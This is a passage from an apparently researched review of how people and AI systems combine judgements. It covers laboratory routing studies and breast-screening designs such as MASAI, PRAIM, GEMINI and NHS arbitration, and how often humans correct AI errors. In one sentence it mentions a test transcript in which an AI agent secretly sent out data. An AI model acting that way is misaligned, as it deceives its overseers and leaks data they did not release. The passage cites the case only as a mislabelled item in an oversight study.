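An earlier study by an overlapping team did not find the same loss. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that showing people an AI's answers helps mainly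 where the AI is right, and sometimes replaces correct answers they would have given on their own. Shi and colleagues propose testing help that supplies evidence without a verdict, and asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice.

### Choosing between the human and the AI

Even without assistance, an organisation gets the benefit of people's corrections only if it knows when to use them. Shi and colleagues tested three main kinds of routing rule:

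- Take whichever answer comes with higher confidence.
- Use the committee's answer when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.
- Estimate from both confidence scores how likely each side is to be right, and take the likelier one.

They tried these rules in 260 configurations, which varied the dataset, the measure of confidence, the way of rescaling it, and the kind of help. On average, the result was 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources for everything. That estimate is generous, because it counts only the rule that did best on the test questions in each configuration.

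Some rules helped a little. Over all the test questions, choosing between Sonnet and the unaided committees by confidence raised accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%.

Confidence was too weak a signal to do much better. Between a question Sonnet answered correctly and one it got wrong, Sonnet stated higher confidence on the correct one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement within the human committees. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the committee was right. The rule that compared confidence kept the AI's answer in a tie, so it missed all 39 corrections.

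The AI's uncertainty isn't enough reason to send a case to a person either, because the person may be even less likely to know the answer. When Sonnet's five answers to a cultural question were split, the committee was right and Sonnet wrong in 33 cases, and the reverse was true in 17. When its answers to a reasoning puzzle were split, only the committee was right in 11 cases and only Sonnet in 17. A threshold that sends uncertain cases to people would therefore help with the cultural questions but hurt with the puzzles.

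The researchers also used a language model to assign each question to people or to the AI. Its instructions described the kinds of task on which people had outperformed AI in the study by Xu and colleagues, such as spotting emotional manipulation. Assigning questions this way did no better on average than using the AI for everything. The strengths people had shown in one set of tasks were apparently a poor guide to their strengths in another.

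*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such disappointments. It proves that essentially any rule that combines judgements and sometimes beats every judge must do worse than all of them in other situations. This applies to averaging, majority votes and deferring to the most confident judge. Routing can still work, but its designer needs to know how the human's and the AI's errors are related in that job.

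A rule for combining human and AI judgments can also raise average accuracy while correcting fewer of the AI's errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets covering material including medical images, fake videos and online reviews. They compared two arrangements. In one, people saw an AI's advice before making a final decision. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately and a second person broke ties. The tie-break arrangement was 4.45 points more accurate overall and about 10 points more accurate where the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate where the AI was wrong.

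The loss came from the overlap between people's errors and the AI's. When the AI wrongly contradicted a person who was right, people who saw its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. A tie-breaker, who saw only the case, rejected the AI's wrong answer 47% of the time. The arrangement still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital that employs the second reader specifically to catch the AI's misses might reasonably reject this arrangement.

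### How far the results carry over

Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. They rejected one test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. The opportunity of 12.7% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary workplaces. If an AI were wrong in 5% of cases and people were right in 36.7% of those, the opportunity would be only 1.8%. Xu and colleagues, whose AI was 19 points more accurate than their human committees, found an opportunity of 8.9%. By those figures, when only one of the two was right, it was the committee only about a quarter of the time.

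Some of the apparent corrections may also come from errors in the answer keys, since the researchers accepted datasets whose answers were at least 90% accurate. They found one transcript labeled innocent in which the agent had secretly sent out data, as the AI had pointed out. Raters who agreed with the AI about that transcript had been counted as relying on it too much.

The raters were members of the public, and experts might correct more errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Each physician and model could list up to five diagnoses. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The committees in the study by Shi and colleagues had a similar rate, 36.7%,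 but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Groups of five physicians included the diagnosis the model had missed 55% to 65% of the time. An organisation with a single overseer shouldn't assume that person will correct as many errors as a group would.

Another weakness is that the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and did not establish that they had assigned people at random, so the raters who received help may have differed from those who did not. On the robot tasks, for example, 11 people worked without help and 43 worked with subtasks. But a less able group would probably have done worse on all kinds of question. The groups with help did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, which fits people moving towards the AI's answers.

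The study can't show which kind of help was worse, since it used only Sonnet for one and only Gemini for the other. The models that helped people could not search the web, but the models that answered alone could on the factual and cultural questions. This difference probably contributed to the 26.3-point fall in accuracy when people received suggested answers to the factual questions. It also means the advice people saw sometimes differed from the answer the researchers scored as the AI's.

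### How a team can measure it

A team can't safely borrow these numbers, but it can produce its own, and doing so is worth the effort. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows mathematically that decision-makers who know how their own errors relate to the AI's can benefit from any new information in its predictions. If they don't know how accurate the AI is, a gain over working alone is much harder to guarantee. Negatively correlated errors are enough to guarantee one if the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative. When the errors are positively correlated, as Byun and Wilder found on forecasting and social science benchmarks, the AI must be informative enough, and the person unreliable enough, to outweigh the overlap.

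Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals audit this overlap before adopting an AI. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the AI in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71%. They suggest a hospital might reject any tool whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and the AI in the example reaches 2.1 times. That threshold seems too strict. The clinician is right in four fifths of the cases the AI gets wrong, and always choosing the correct answer when either has it would reduce the error rate from the AI's 7.5% to 1.5%. By their own calculation, even a pair with unrelated errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases. A team deciding whether people add anything would do better to look at opportunity, risk and human accuracy on the AI's errors.

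The following procedure combines their audit with the measures from Shi and colleagues.

1. Collect cases from the team's own work and establish the correct answers without consulting the AI or the overseers. The number of AI errors matters more than the total number of cases. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, 1,000 cases supply about 100 errors, enough to estimate human accuracy on them to within about ten points either way.
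2. Have the future overseers judge every case without help, and run a fixed version of the AI on the same information. Neither side should see the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first.
3. Count the cases in which both are right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, and both are wrong. Calculate opportunity, risk and human accuracy on the AI's errors, and repeat the count for the errors that could do serious harm.
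4. Randomly assign overseers to work with or without the AI's help on the same new cases, and compare their accuracy where the AI is wrong. Keep any committees the same size, because larger ones tend to score higher. If people answer before they see advice, record both answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes measures of how often people keep a right answer against wrong advice, and how often they give up a wrong answer for right advice.
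5. Write down any routing rule before testing it on cases that played no part in its design. Compare the result with the better member's score, and check how many of the available human corrections the rule used.
6. Repeat the measurement when the AI changes, and at intervals in between. A new version can be more accurate overall and still leave people with less to add, if its remaining errors fall on cases that people also get wrong.

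## Choosing who reads what: designs tried in breast screening

Once a team has measured which of the AI's errors its people can correct, it has to decide who reads which cases and how much they know of the AI's assessment when they do. These choices determine which skills the people need. Researchers have tried or simulated five main designs in breast screening, each as an alternative to having two humans read each case.

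| Design | What people see, and when | AI errors people can still catch | Skill demanded | Skill dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second reader | The first reader sees nothing from the AI. Arbiters see its flags. | Missed cancers, if the one human reader spots them; false alarms, at arbitration | Unaided detection by a single reader; adjudication | The second reader's unaided detection |
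| AI sorts mammograms into single or double reading | Readers see a risk score from the start, and marks on the image at the end. | Missed cancers and false alarms, though only one person looks at most mammograms | Unaided detection despite a reassuring score; reliance judgement | A second look at lower-scored mammograms |
| AI tags mammograms as normal, and prompts readers who pass a suspicious one | Readers see the "normal" tag before reading, and a prompt only after passing the mammogram. | Cancers wrongly tagged as normal; false prompts | Unaided detection despite the tag; adjudication between one's own verdict and the AI's | None formally, though readers spend less time on tagged mammograms |
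| AI adds a check after two humans | Readers see nothing until both have finished. Arbiters then see the AI's extra flags. | Missed cancers, as in ordinary double reading; false alarms, at arbitration | Unaided detection by two readers; adjudication of mostly false alarms | None |
| AI decides alone when confident | Readers see only the mammograms that the AI refers to them. | None on the mammograms the AI decides | Unaided detection on harder mammograms; monitoring of the AI's overall performance | Routine reading of clear cases |

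### The AI replaces the second reader

In this design one radiologist reads every mammogram without help, the AI reads it separately, and arbiters settle the disagreements. Kelly and colleagues simulated it using records from five NHS screening services, replacing the second reader's opinion with the AI's. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%. But more cases went to arbitration, and arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. If each arbitration reading is counted as five ordinary ones, the extra arbitration used up a fifth of the saving and left a 32% cut in total reading time. Some services employ radiographers who read mammograms but don't arbitrate, so the design also moves work onto a smaller group of staff.

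In the simulation, one human and the AI found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had found, 35 of them high-risk. These misses happen when the first reader and the AI both clear a woman whom the second reader would have flagged. Arbitration can't correct them, because arbiters see only flagged cases. The first reader's unaided detection is therefore the only protection against the AI's misses.

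The 231 gains are less certain than the 40 losses. The simulated detection rates, 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and about 8.6 without it, both exceed the 7.6 per 1,000 that doctors diagnosed at the original screens, so both must include some women who were flagged but whose cancers were diagnosed only later. To catch these cancers at screening, an arbiter would have had to uphold the AI's flag, and further tests would have had to find a tumour that may still have been tiny.

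In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that came closer to live use, two radiologists and the AI all read the same mammograms, and the researchers compared what different pairs found. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to the summary in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). A much larger UK trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is replacing the second reader with software, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

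### The AI sorts mammograms into single and double reading

The strongest evidence for any of the five designs comes from MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, which randomly assigned about 105,900 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists saw the score before they began reading but switched on the AI's marks on suspicious areas only at the end. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

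The researchers showed the scores early to bias the readers. Radiologists who know that cancer is very rare among low-scored mammograms and common among high-scored ones should raise fewer false alarms in the first set and miss fewer cancers in the second. The AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Its readers found 338 cancers, against 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

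The readers achieved this result while rejecting most of the AI's alarms. The AI gave the top score to 7.2% of mammograms, but the readers recalled only 2.1% of all the women and 38.9% of those in the riskiest group. Accepting every alarm would have sent thousands of healthy women for tests, so the design relies heavily on readers who can tell a false alarm from a true one.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover two years of follow-up.

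| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was at most 20% higher. A programme can therefore nearly halve its readings without having many more interval cancers, though the trial does not establish that it would have fewer.

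The rise in sensitivity looks more decisive but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the 65 additional ones in the AI group probably have counterparts in the control group that nobody has found yet. Some of those will turn up at the next screening round, when they are larger. Others might never have caused harm, yet finding them also raises sensitivity. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have reached 78.4%. Reassuringly, the additional cancers were mostly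 small invasive ones, and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, than the control group.

The gain in detection grew during the trial, from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers may have been learning to work with the AI, since follow-up tests on recalled women showed them which of its flags were right. Most of the laboratory experiments on human-AI teams gave people no such feedback. However, the Swedish readers got quick feedback only on the women they recalled.

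MASAI tested the scores, marks and sorting together, so it can't show which of them produced its results. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, plans to run the same AI on the control group's mammograms. That would show whether readers who knew the scores raised fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and missed fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

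A 2026 American study suggests that scores and marks alone may add little. Each mammogram had only one reader, so the AI could help the radiologist but not replace a second reading. Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins compared 21,630 mammograms from before their hospital adopted the AI with 24,520 from afterwards. Detection rose from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recall from 12.3% to 12.8%, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. Neither change was statistically significant. By a rough calculation from these numbers, the true change in detection could be anywhere from 1.2 fewer to 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women, so the study does not rule out a benefit as large as the Swedish one.

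The recalls are more informative. The AI rated 61% of the later mammograms as low-risk, and radiologists still recalled 8.5% of those women. Eight cancers were found among the roughly 1,280 women recalled. The radiologists had the same kind of information that was supposed to make the Swedish readers less suspicious of low-risk mammograms, but it did not reduce the overall recall rate. Radiologists who recall one woman in eight are also less likely to need an AI to make them suspicious than those who recall one in fifty.

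### The AI tags normal mammograms and prompts readers who pass a suspicious one

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, tested a design in which the AI can flag a mammogram either before or after the radiologist reads it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one reader who used the AI. The software tags the least suspicious mammograms, well over half of the total, as normal, and readers can see the tag in their worklist. The most suspicious 1.5% are not flagged at first, but if the radiologist judges one of these normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the reader to reconsider. The remaining mammograms get neither a tag nor an alert.

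The researchers could therefore count separately what each side found after the other had judged a mammogram unsuspicious.

| | Prompts after a reader passed a mammogram | Consensus referrals despite a "normal" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Recalls | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 38 | 1 |

On these figures, for every cancer the humans caught that the AI had missed, the AI caught ten that the humans had missed, with far fewer needless recalls. Readers also had to choose between their own verdict and the AI's, and they accepted 1,077 of its prompts, just under half. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 they rejected were cancers.

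The comparison probably overstates the AI's benefit somewhat. Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. But each woman had two readers, and one reader's verdict alone triggered the prompt. In some cases the other reader may already have been suspicious, which would have sent the woman to a consensus conference (the German form of arbitration) without any prompt.

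The 20 cancers may understate how many humans can find. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, against 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a prompt. In the control group, where readers reported without the AI software, it would have tagged 107,164 mammograms as normal. Readers found 25 cancers among these, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 among tagged mammograms in the AI group. Chance or differences between the women could explain the gap. The tag did not obviously make readers less suspicious, since both groups sent about 5% of these mammograms to consensus. Even at the higher rate, such cancers are extremely rare.

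Radiologists' choices complicate all the comparisons between the groups. They could decide for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some read the tagged ones with it and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once, and because colleagues' annotations were easier to display in a consensus conference if everyone used the same program. As a result, the AI group had more of the mammograms that were unlikely to show cancer.

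To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely each pair of readers was to use the AI on a mammogram with or without the tag. They gave the most weight to mammograms on which the readers were about equally likely to use the AI or not. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it, and the correction changed these to 6.7 and 5.7. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from the statistical adjustment. The adjustment is sensible, and a check with a dummy intervention found almost no spurious effect. However, the adjustment distinguishes only between tagged and untagged mammograms. If radiologists also moved the most suspicious untagged mammograms to their usual software, the true benefit could be even larger.

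Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. The AI group's 20 cancers in those mammograms, out of 1,679 in the whole group, would have been missed. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

### The AI adds a check after two humans

The most cautious design leaves double reading as it is and uses the AI afterwards. In GEMINI, the study by de Vries and colleagues, two humans at a screening service in Aberdeen read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, with arbitration where necessary. Human arbiters received the AI's result and marks only if this process had ended in a decision against recall and the AI had flagged the case for recall. This happened 1,345 times. Routine reading had found cancer in 106 women. The arbiters recalled 55 more women,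 11 of whom had cancer. In four of those 11 cases, human arbiters had already decided against recall once.

The arbiters here had to find about one cancer in every 120 cases the AI flagged. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the cases. In 54% of the cases they rejected, earlier mammograms showed that the marked area had not notably changed, and in another 30% the area looked benign. So the arbiters most often overruled the AI because they knew the woman's history, rather than because they read the current image better. They rejected 1,290 cases in all, and it will take three years to learn how many of those women had cancer.

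Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a similar arrangement with 15,356 German women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The consensus conference then reviewed the cases the radiologists found suspicious and all those to which the AI gave its top score. The number of cases sent to consensus rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. The 149 extra recalls led to the detection of ten more cancers, or about 15 extra recalls per extra cancer, compared with five in Aberdeen.

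The German study is especially useful because it lists which cancers the humans and the AI each missed. Of the 115 cancers, the two humans found 105 and the AI found 102. The AI found ten that the humans missed, and the humans found 13 that the AI missed, so they complemented each other. The missed cancers also differed in kind. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found belonged to a hormone-sensitive group with a relatively good prognosis. The 13 that the AI missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive. Cancers that start in the milk-producing lobules are often hard to see. The AI found 13 of the 14 in the study, while the average human reader found seven. The numbers in each category are small, and because the study had no long follow-up, the count excludes cancers that everyone missed.

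Adding the AI creates more work for human readers, so de Vries and colleagues simulated ways to offset it. In their preferred version, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman is healthy, and the additional check stays in place. This would have kept the 10.4% gain in cancers detected and reduced human readings by 31% if one person arbitrated, or 19% if three did. The simulation assumes that the first reader would be just as careful knowing that no colleague would look at most of the mammograms. In Lehnen and colleagues' data, one average reader plus the AI would have found about 111 of the 115 cancers, four or five fewer than both readers and the AI together.

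### The AI decides alone when it is confident

All the designs so far keep at least one human reader for every mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used 41,469 past examinations to simulate a design in which AI reads some mammograms alone. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the rule. For each mammogram, the AI estimates the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

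The AI's predictions were rated as certain for 38% of the mammograms. If the AI alone had read those, screening would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading, with almost the same recall rate. It would have missed one cancer that the original screening had found, an early non-invasive one on which the two readers had disagreed. Of all the women recalled, 19% would have been recalled without a radiologist seeing their images.

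This routing rule was more successful than the confidence rules tested on general questions, and it separated easy mammograms from hard ones well. On a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.96 when certain and 0.87 when uncertain. But radiologists also made more mistakes on the cases it handed over, Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The design saves readings because the AI can manage the easy cases, and there is no sign that it finds more cancer.

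In Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tried a simpler version on new patients. The AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that among 31,301 women, human workload fell by 63.6%, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 and recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The rise in detection came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture, detection and recall stayed about the same. The American study that found no benefit used tomosynthesis throughout, so the type of image may explain its result just as well as the use of a single reader does.

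Autonomous triage is starting to move from trials into practice. Vara, the company whose software PRAIM tested, has received European certification for a system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The certification covers a monitoring system that sets each site's operating point and tracks changes in the site's mammography machines. Acting on the monitoring system's output is more a job for an oversight expert than for a radiologist.

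Another design shows radiologists the AI's uncertainty and lets them decide. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 93% for a system of this kind. Of the mammograms it passed, 94.6% were free of cancer. In ordinary screening, the share of all mammograms that are free of cancer is higher than that, so the test cases must have contained far more cancer than is usual in a clinic. The system's effect on readers in routine screening is still unknown.

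### Complementary errors or repeated work

These studies differed in their AI systems, the women screened and recall rates, so their designs are hard to compare. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, avoided this problem by applying 11 designs to the same 122,969 Norwegian examinations. They combined the original readers' recorded opinions with scores from 1 to 10 that the AI produced afterwards. Seven of the comparisons, counting ordinary double reading, show where human effort is worthwhile.

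| Who reads | Human readings saved | Cancers found, of 752 |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans read everything | 0% | 752 |
| Two humans read scores 6–10, one reads 1–5 | 25% | 747 |
| Two humans read scores 6–10, nobody reads 1–5 | 50% | 735 |
| One human and the AI read everything | 50% | 721 |
| One human reads scores 6–10, nobody reads 1–5 | 75% | 651 |
| Two humans read score 10, nobody reads 1–9 | 90% | 653 |
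| The AI alone, recalling as many women as two humans did | 100% | 555 |

Adding a second human reader for the higher-scored half raises the number of cancers found from 651 to 735, a gain of 84 for about 61,500 readings. Using the same number of readings to give the lower-scored half a single human reader raises it from 735 to 747, a gain of 12, and a second reader there adds only five more. The records are biased towards the humans, because the 752 cancers are by definition the ones that two humans found. For instance, the design with one human and the AI misses 31 of them, but it would also have sent 77 interval cancers to a consensus meeting, where readers might have caught some. The bias affects the comparison between the two halves less, since it concerns the same readers working on different mammograms.

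Replacing the second reader with AI and adding an AI check after two human readers both depend on humans and AI missing different cancers. To preserve that difference, both designs hide the AI's opinion until the human readers have given theirs. In PRAIM, too, the alert appears only after the radiologist has committed to a verdict. A programme that chooses any of these designs needs readers who can still find cancer unaided. If their reading drifted towards the AI's, the two would start to miss the same cancers and the benefit would shrink.

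Reading mammograms that the AI has already scored as low-risk or tagged as normal mostly repeats the AI's work. In PRAIM, this found one cancer for every 7,700 tagged mammograms. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, as most in MASAI did, would help find such a cancer about once every two and a half years. The first reader in MASAI reads both high-scored and low-scored mammograms. On the high-scored ones, the reader searches before seeing the AI's marks, so each can correct the other. The low-scored ones are much more numerous, and there the reader repeats the AI's search after seeing a score that indicates cancer is unlikely.

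Letting the AI decide when it is confident removes much of this repetition, and present evidence suggests that few additional cancers are missed as a result. The strongest reason to keep some repetition is that human readings of low-scored mammograms give early warning if the AI begins to miss cancers, for instance after a clinic changes its machines. Without them, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or more later. A programme could get that warning by having people read a random sample of low-scored mammograms, provided the sample is large enough to detect such rare errors and the readers don't know the scores.

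Better software may widen the gap between the two kinds of design. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of the AI used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the ones people miss at screening, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0% before. An upgrade like this leaves fewer cancers for a human to find among the low-scored mammograms, while the AI remains about as useful as an independent check on human readers.

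## Settling disagreements: what arbitration demands

In most of the designs tried in breast screening, an arbiter decides disputed cases, so an AI that spots a cancer helps the woman only if the arbiter accepts its finding. Simulations usually leave out arbitration. Kelly and colleagues estimated that a human and an AI would detect 17.7% more cancers than two humans, but no arbiter had looked at the disputed mammograms. In the companion study, Warren and colleagues had real arbiters review disputes from two of the same screening services, and most of the AI's advantage disappeared.

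Arbitration in breast screening takes different skills from ordinary mammogram reading, above all the ability to decide with good specificity, according to Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016). Arbiters can clear false alarms but can't catch a cancer that every reader missed. The guidance rests on expert opinion, and the government has since withdrawn it, according to *Breast screening: arbitration guidance*.

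### What reaches an arbiter

Under the NHS rule that sends only disagreements to arbitration, a woman whom both readers want to recall goes straight to a clinic for further tests. Under the rule that sends every proposed recall to arbitration, an arbiter reviews her case first. Kelly and colleagues studied five services. The three that arbitrated only disagreements did so for 2.7% to 3.9% of women, while the two that arbitrated every proposed recall did so for 5.6% and 12.1%.

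Arbiters look at the new mammograms and any from the previous round. They can also see what the two readers decided, often with a written comment or a diagram showing the suspicious area.

Even without AI, most disputed findings are harmless. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reviewed 5,635 arbitrations in and around Coventry. Arbiters recalled 27% of the women, and clinics found 128 cancers, about one for every 44 disputes. Of these cancers, 61% measured 15 mm or less, compared with 48% of those both readers had flagged. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) includes a review by Robinson and Johnston of 815 disagreements at a unit in Northern Ireland. Arbiters there recalled 38% of the women and found one cancer for every 20 disputes. An arbiter therefore usually judges a faint or ambiguous finding that one trained reader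 has already dismissed.

### A direct comparison of two arms

Warren and colleagues took the records of 50,000 women from two London services, each using one of the two rules. They analysed the 45,602 women whose mammograms the AI could process and whose clinical records were good enough, and counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months. The human arm used the two original readers' recorded opinions, while the AI arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the Google system's result.

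Whenever the local rule called for arbitration, two people from a pool of 22 accredited readers made a new decision together. This produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. The pairs judged disputes in both arms, so the artificial setting should have affected both. The readers had 13.5 years of experience on average, but only one had used AI before. The company trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed the AI's decision beside the true answer.

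The pairs first studied the new mammograms and any earlier ones. In the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes together. They could not see how confident the AI was about a box or what kind of abnormality it had found. If they recalled the woman, they drew their own box around the area that worried them, which later let the researchers check whether everyone had looked at the same spot.

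The study tested whether the AI arm was non-inferior to the human arm, meaning no more than five percentage points worse. The AI arm easily met this standard. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Five points is a generous margin for specificity, since a loss that large could more than double the number of needless recalls, but the confidence intervals rule out a loss of even one point on either measure.

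Arbitration became a larger part of the work. The share of women who needed it rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the service that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the service that arbitrated every proposed recall. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively.

At the service that arbitrated only disagreements, the recall rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.7%, probably because of that rule. When two human readers make the same false alarm, the woman goes for tests without an arbiter seeing her images. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the AI and the first reader agreed on a recall about half as often as two humans did (fewer than 400 women instead of about 750). More of the doubtful recalls therefore went to an arbiter, who could stop them. The other service already arbitrated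 all proposed recalls, and its recall rate barely changed.

### Where the AI's advantage went

The next table shows the share of each group that at least one reader flagged before arbitration and the share that the arm finally recalled. The bottom row gives specificity.

| | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
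| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Women without cancer, correctly passed | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

An AI could improve on ordinary screening by catching interval and next-round cancers earlier. The human and the AI together flagged about 124 of these 371 later cancers, while the two humans flagged 51. After arbitration the totals were 31 and 21, so the lead shrank from 73 women to ten. But arbitration in the AI arm also spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a needless recall.

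The arbiters overruled the AI's flags for 93 women with cancer. Of these women, 13 had cancers that the original screening found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. The AI also flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbiters overruled 2,307 of those flags. They made about one harmful override for every 25 useful ones. Accepting all the flags they rejected would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%.

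That ratio makes the arbiters look more discerning than they were, because the AI flagged far more healthy women than women with cancer. A fairer test is whether the arbiters overruled the AI less often when it was right than when it was wrong. The published figures give an approximate answer.

| Outcome for the woman | Flagged by the AI | Overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
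| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbiters recognised the cancers that ordinary screening finds, although some of these cases never went to arbitration because the first reader agreed with the AI. For cancers found later, the arbiters did no better than if they had rejected three quarters of the AI's flags at random.

Distrust of the AI can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in the human arm. Arbitration there dismissed 30 of the 51 cancers (59%) that a human reader had flagged and that were diagnosed later, along with about 60% of the false alarms. The arbiters could not tell these early cancers from harmless findings, regardless of who had flagged them. Arbitration dismissed more of these cancers in the AI arm mainly because more had been flagged there.

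### How many of the 93 show a lack of skill?

An arbiter can reject a correct flag for a good reason. Warren and colleagues compared the AI's boxes with the cancer's true position, which expert readers had marked for 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, along with places where there was none | 20 |
| One cancer correctly, but not another in the same woman | 4 |
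| Only places where there was no cancer | 36 |

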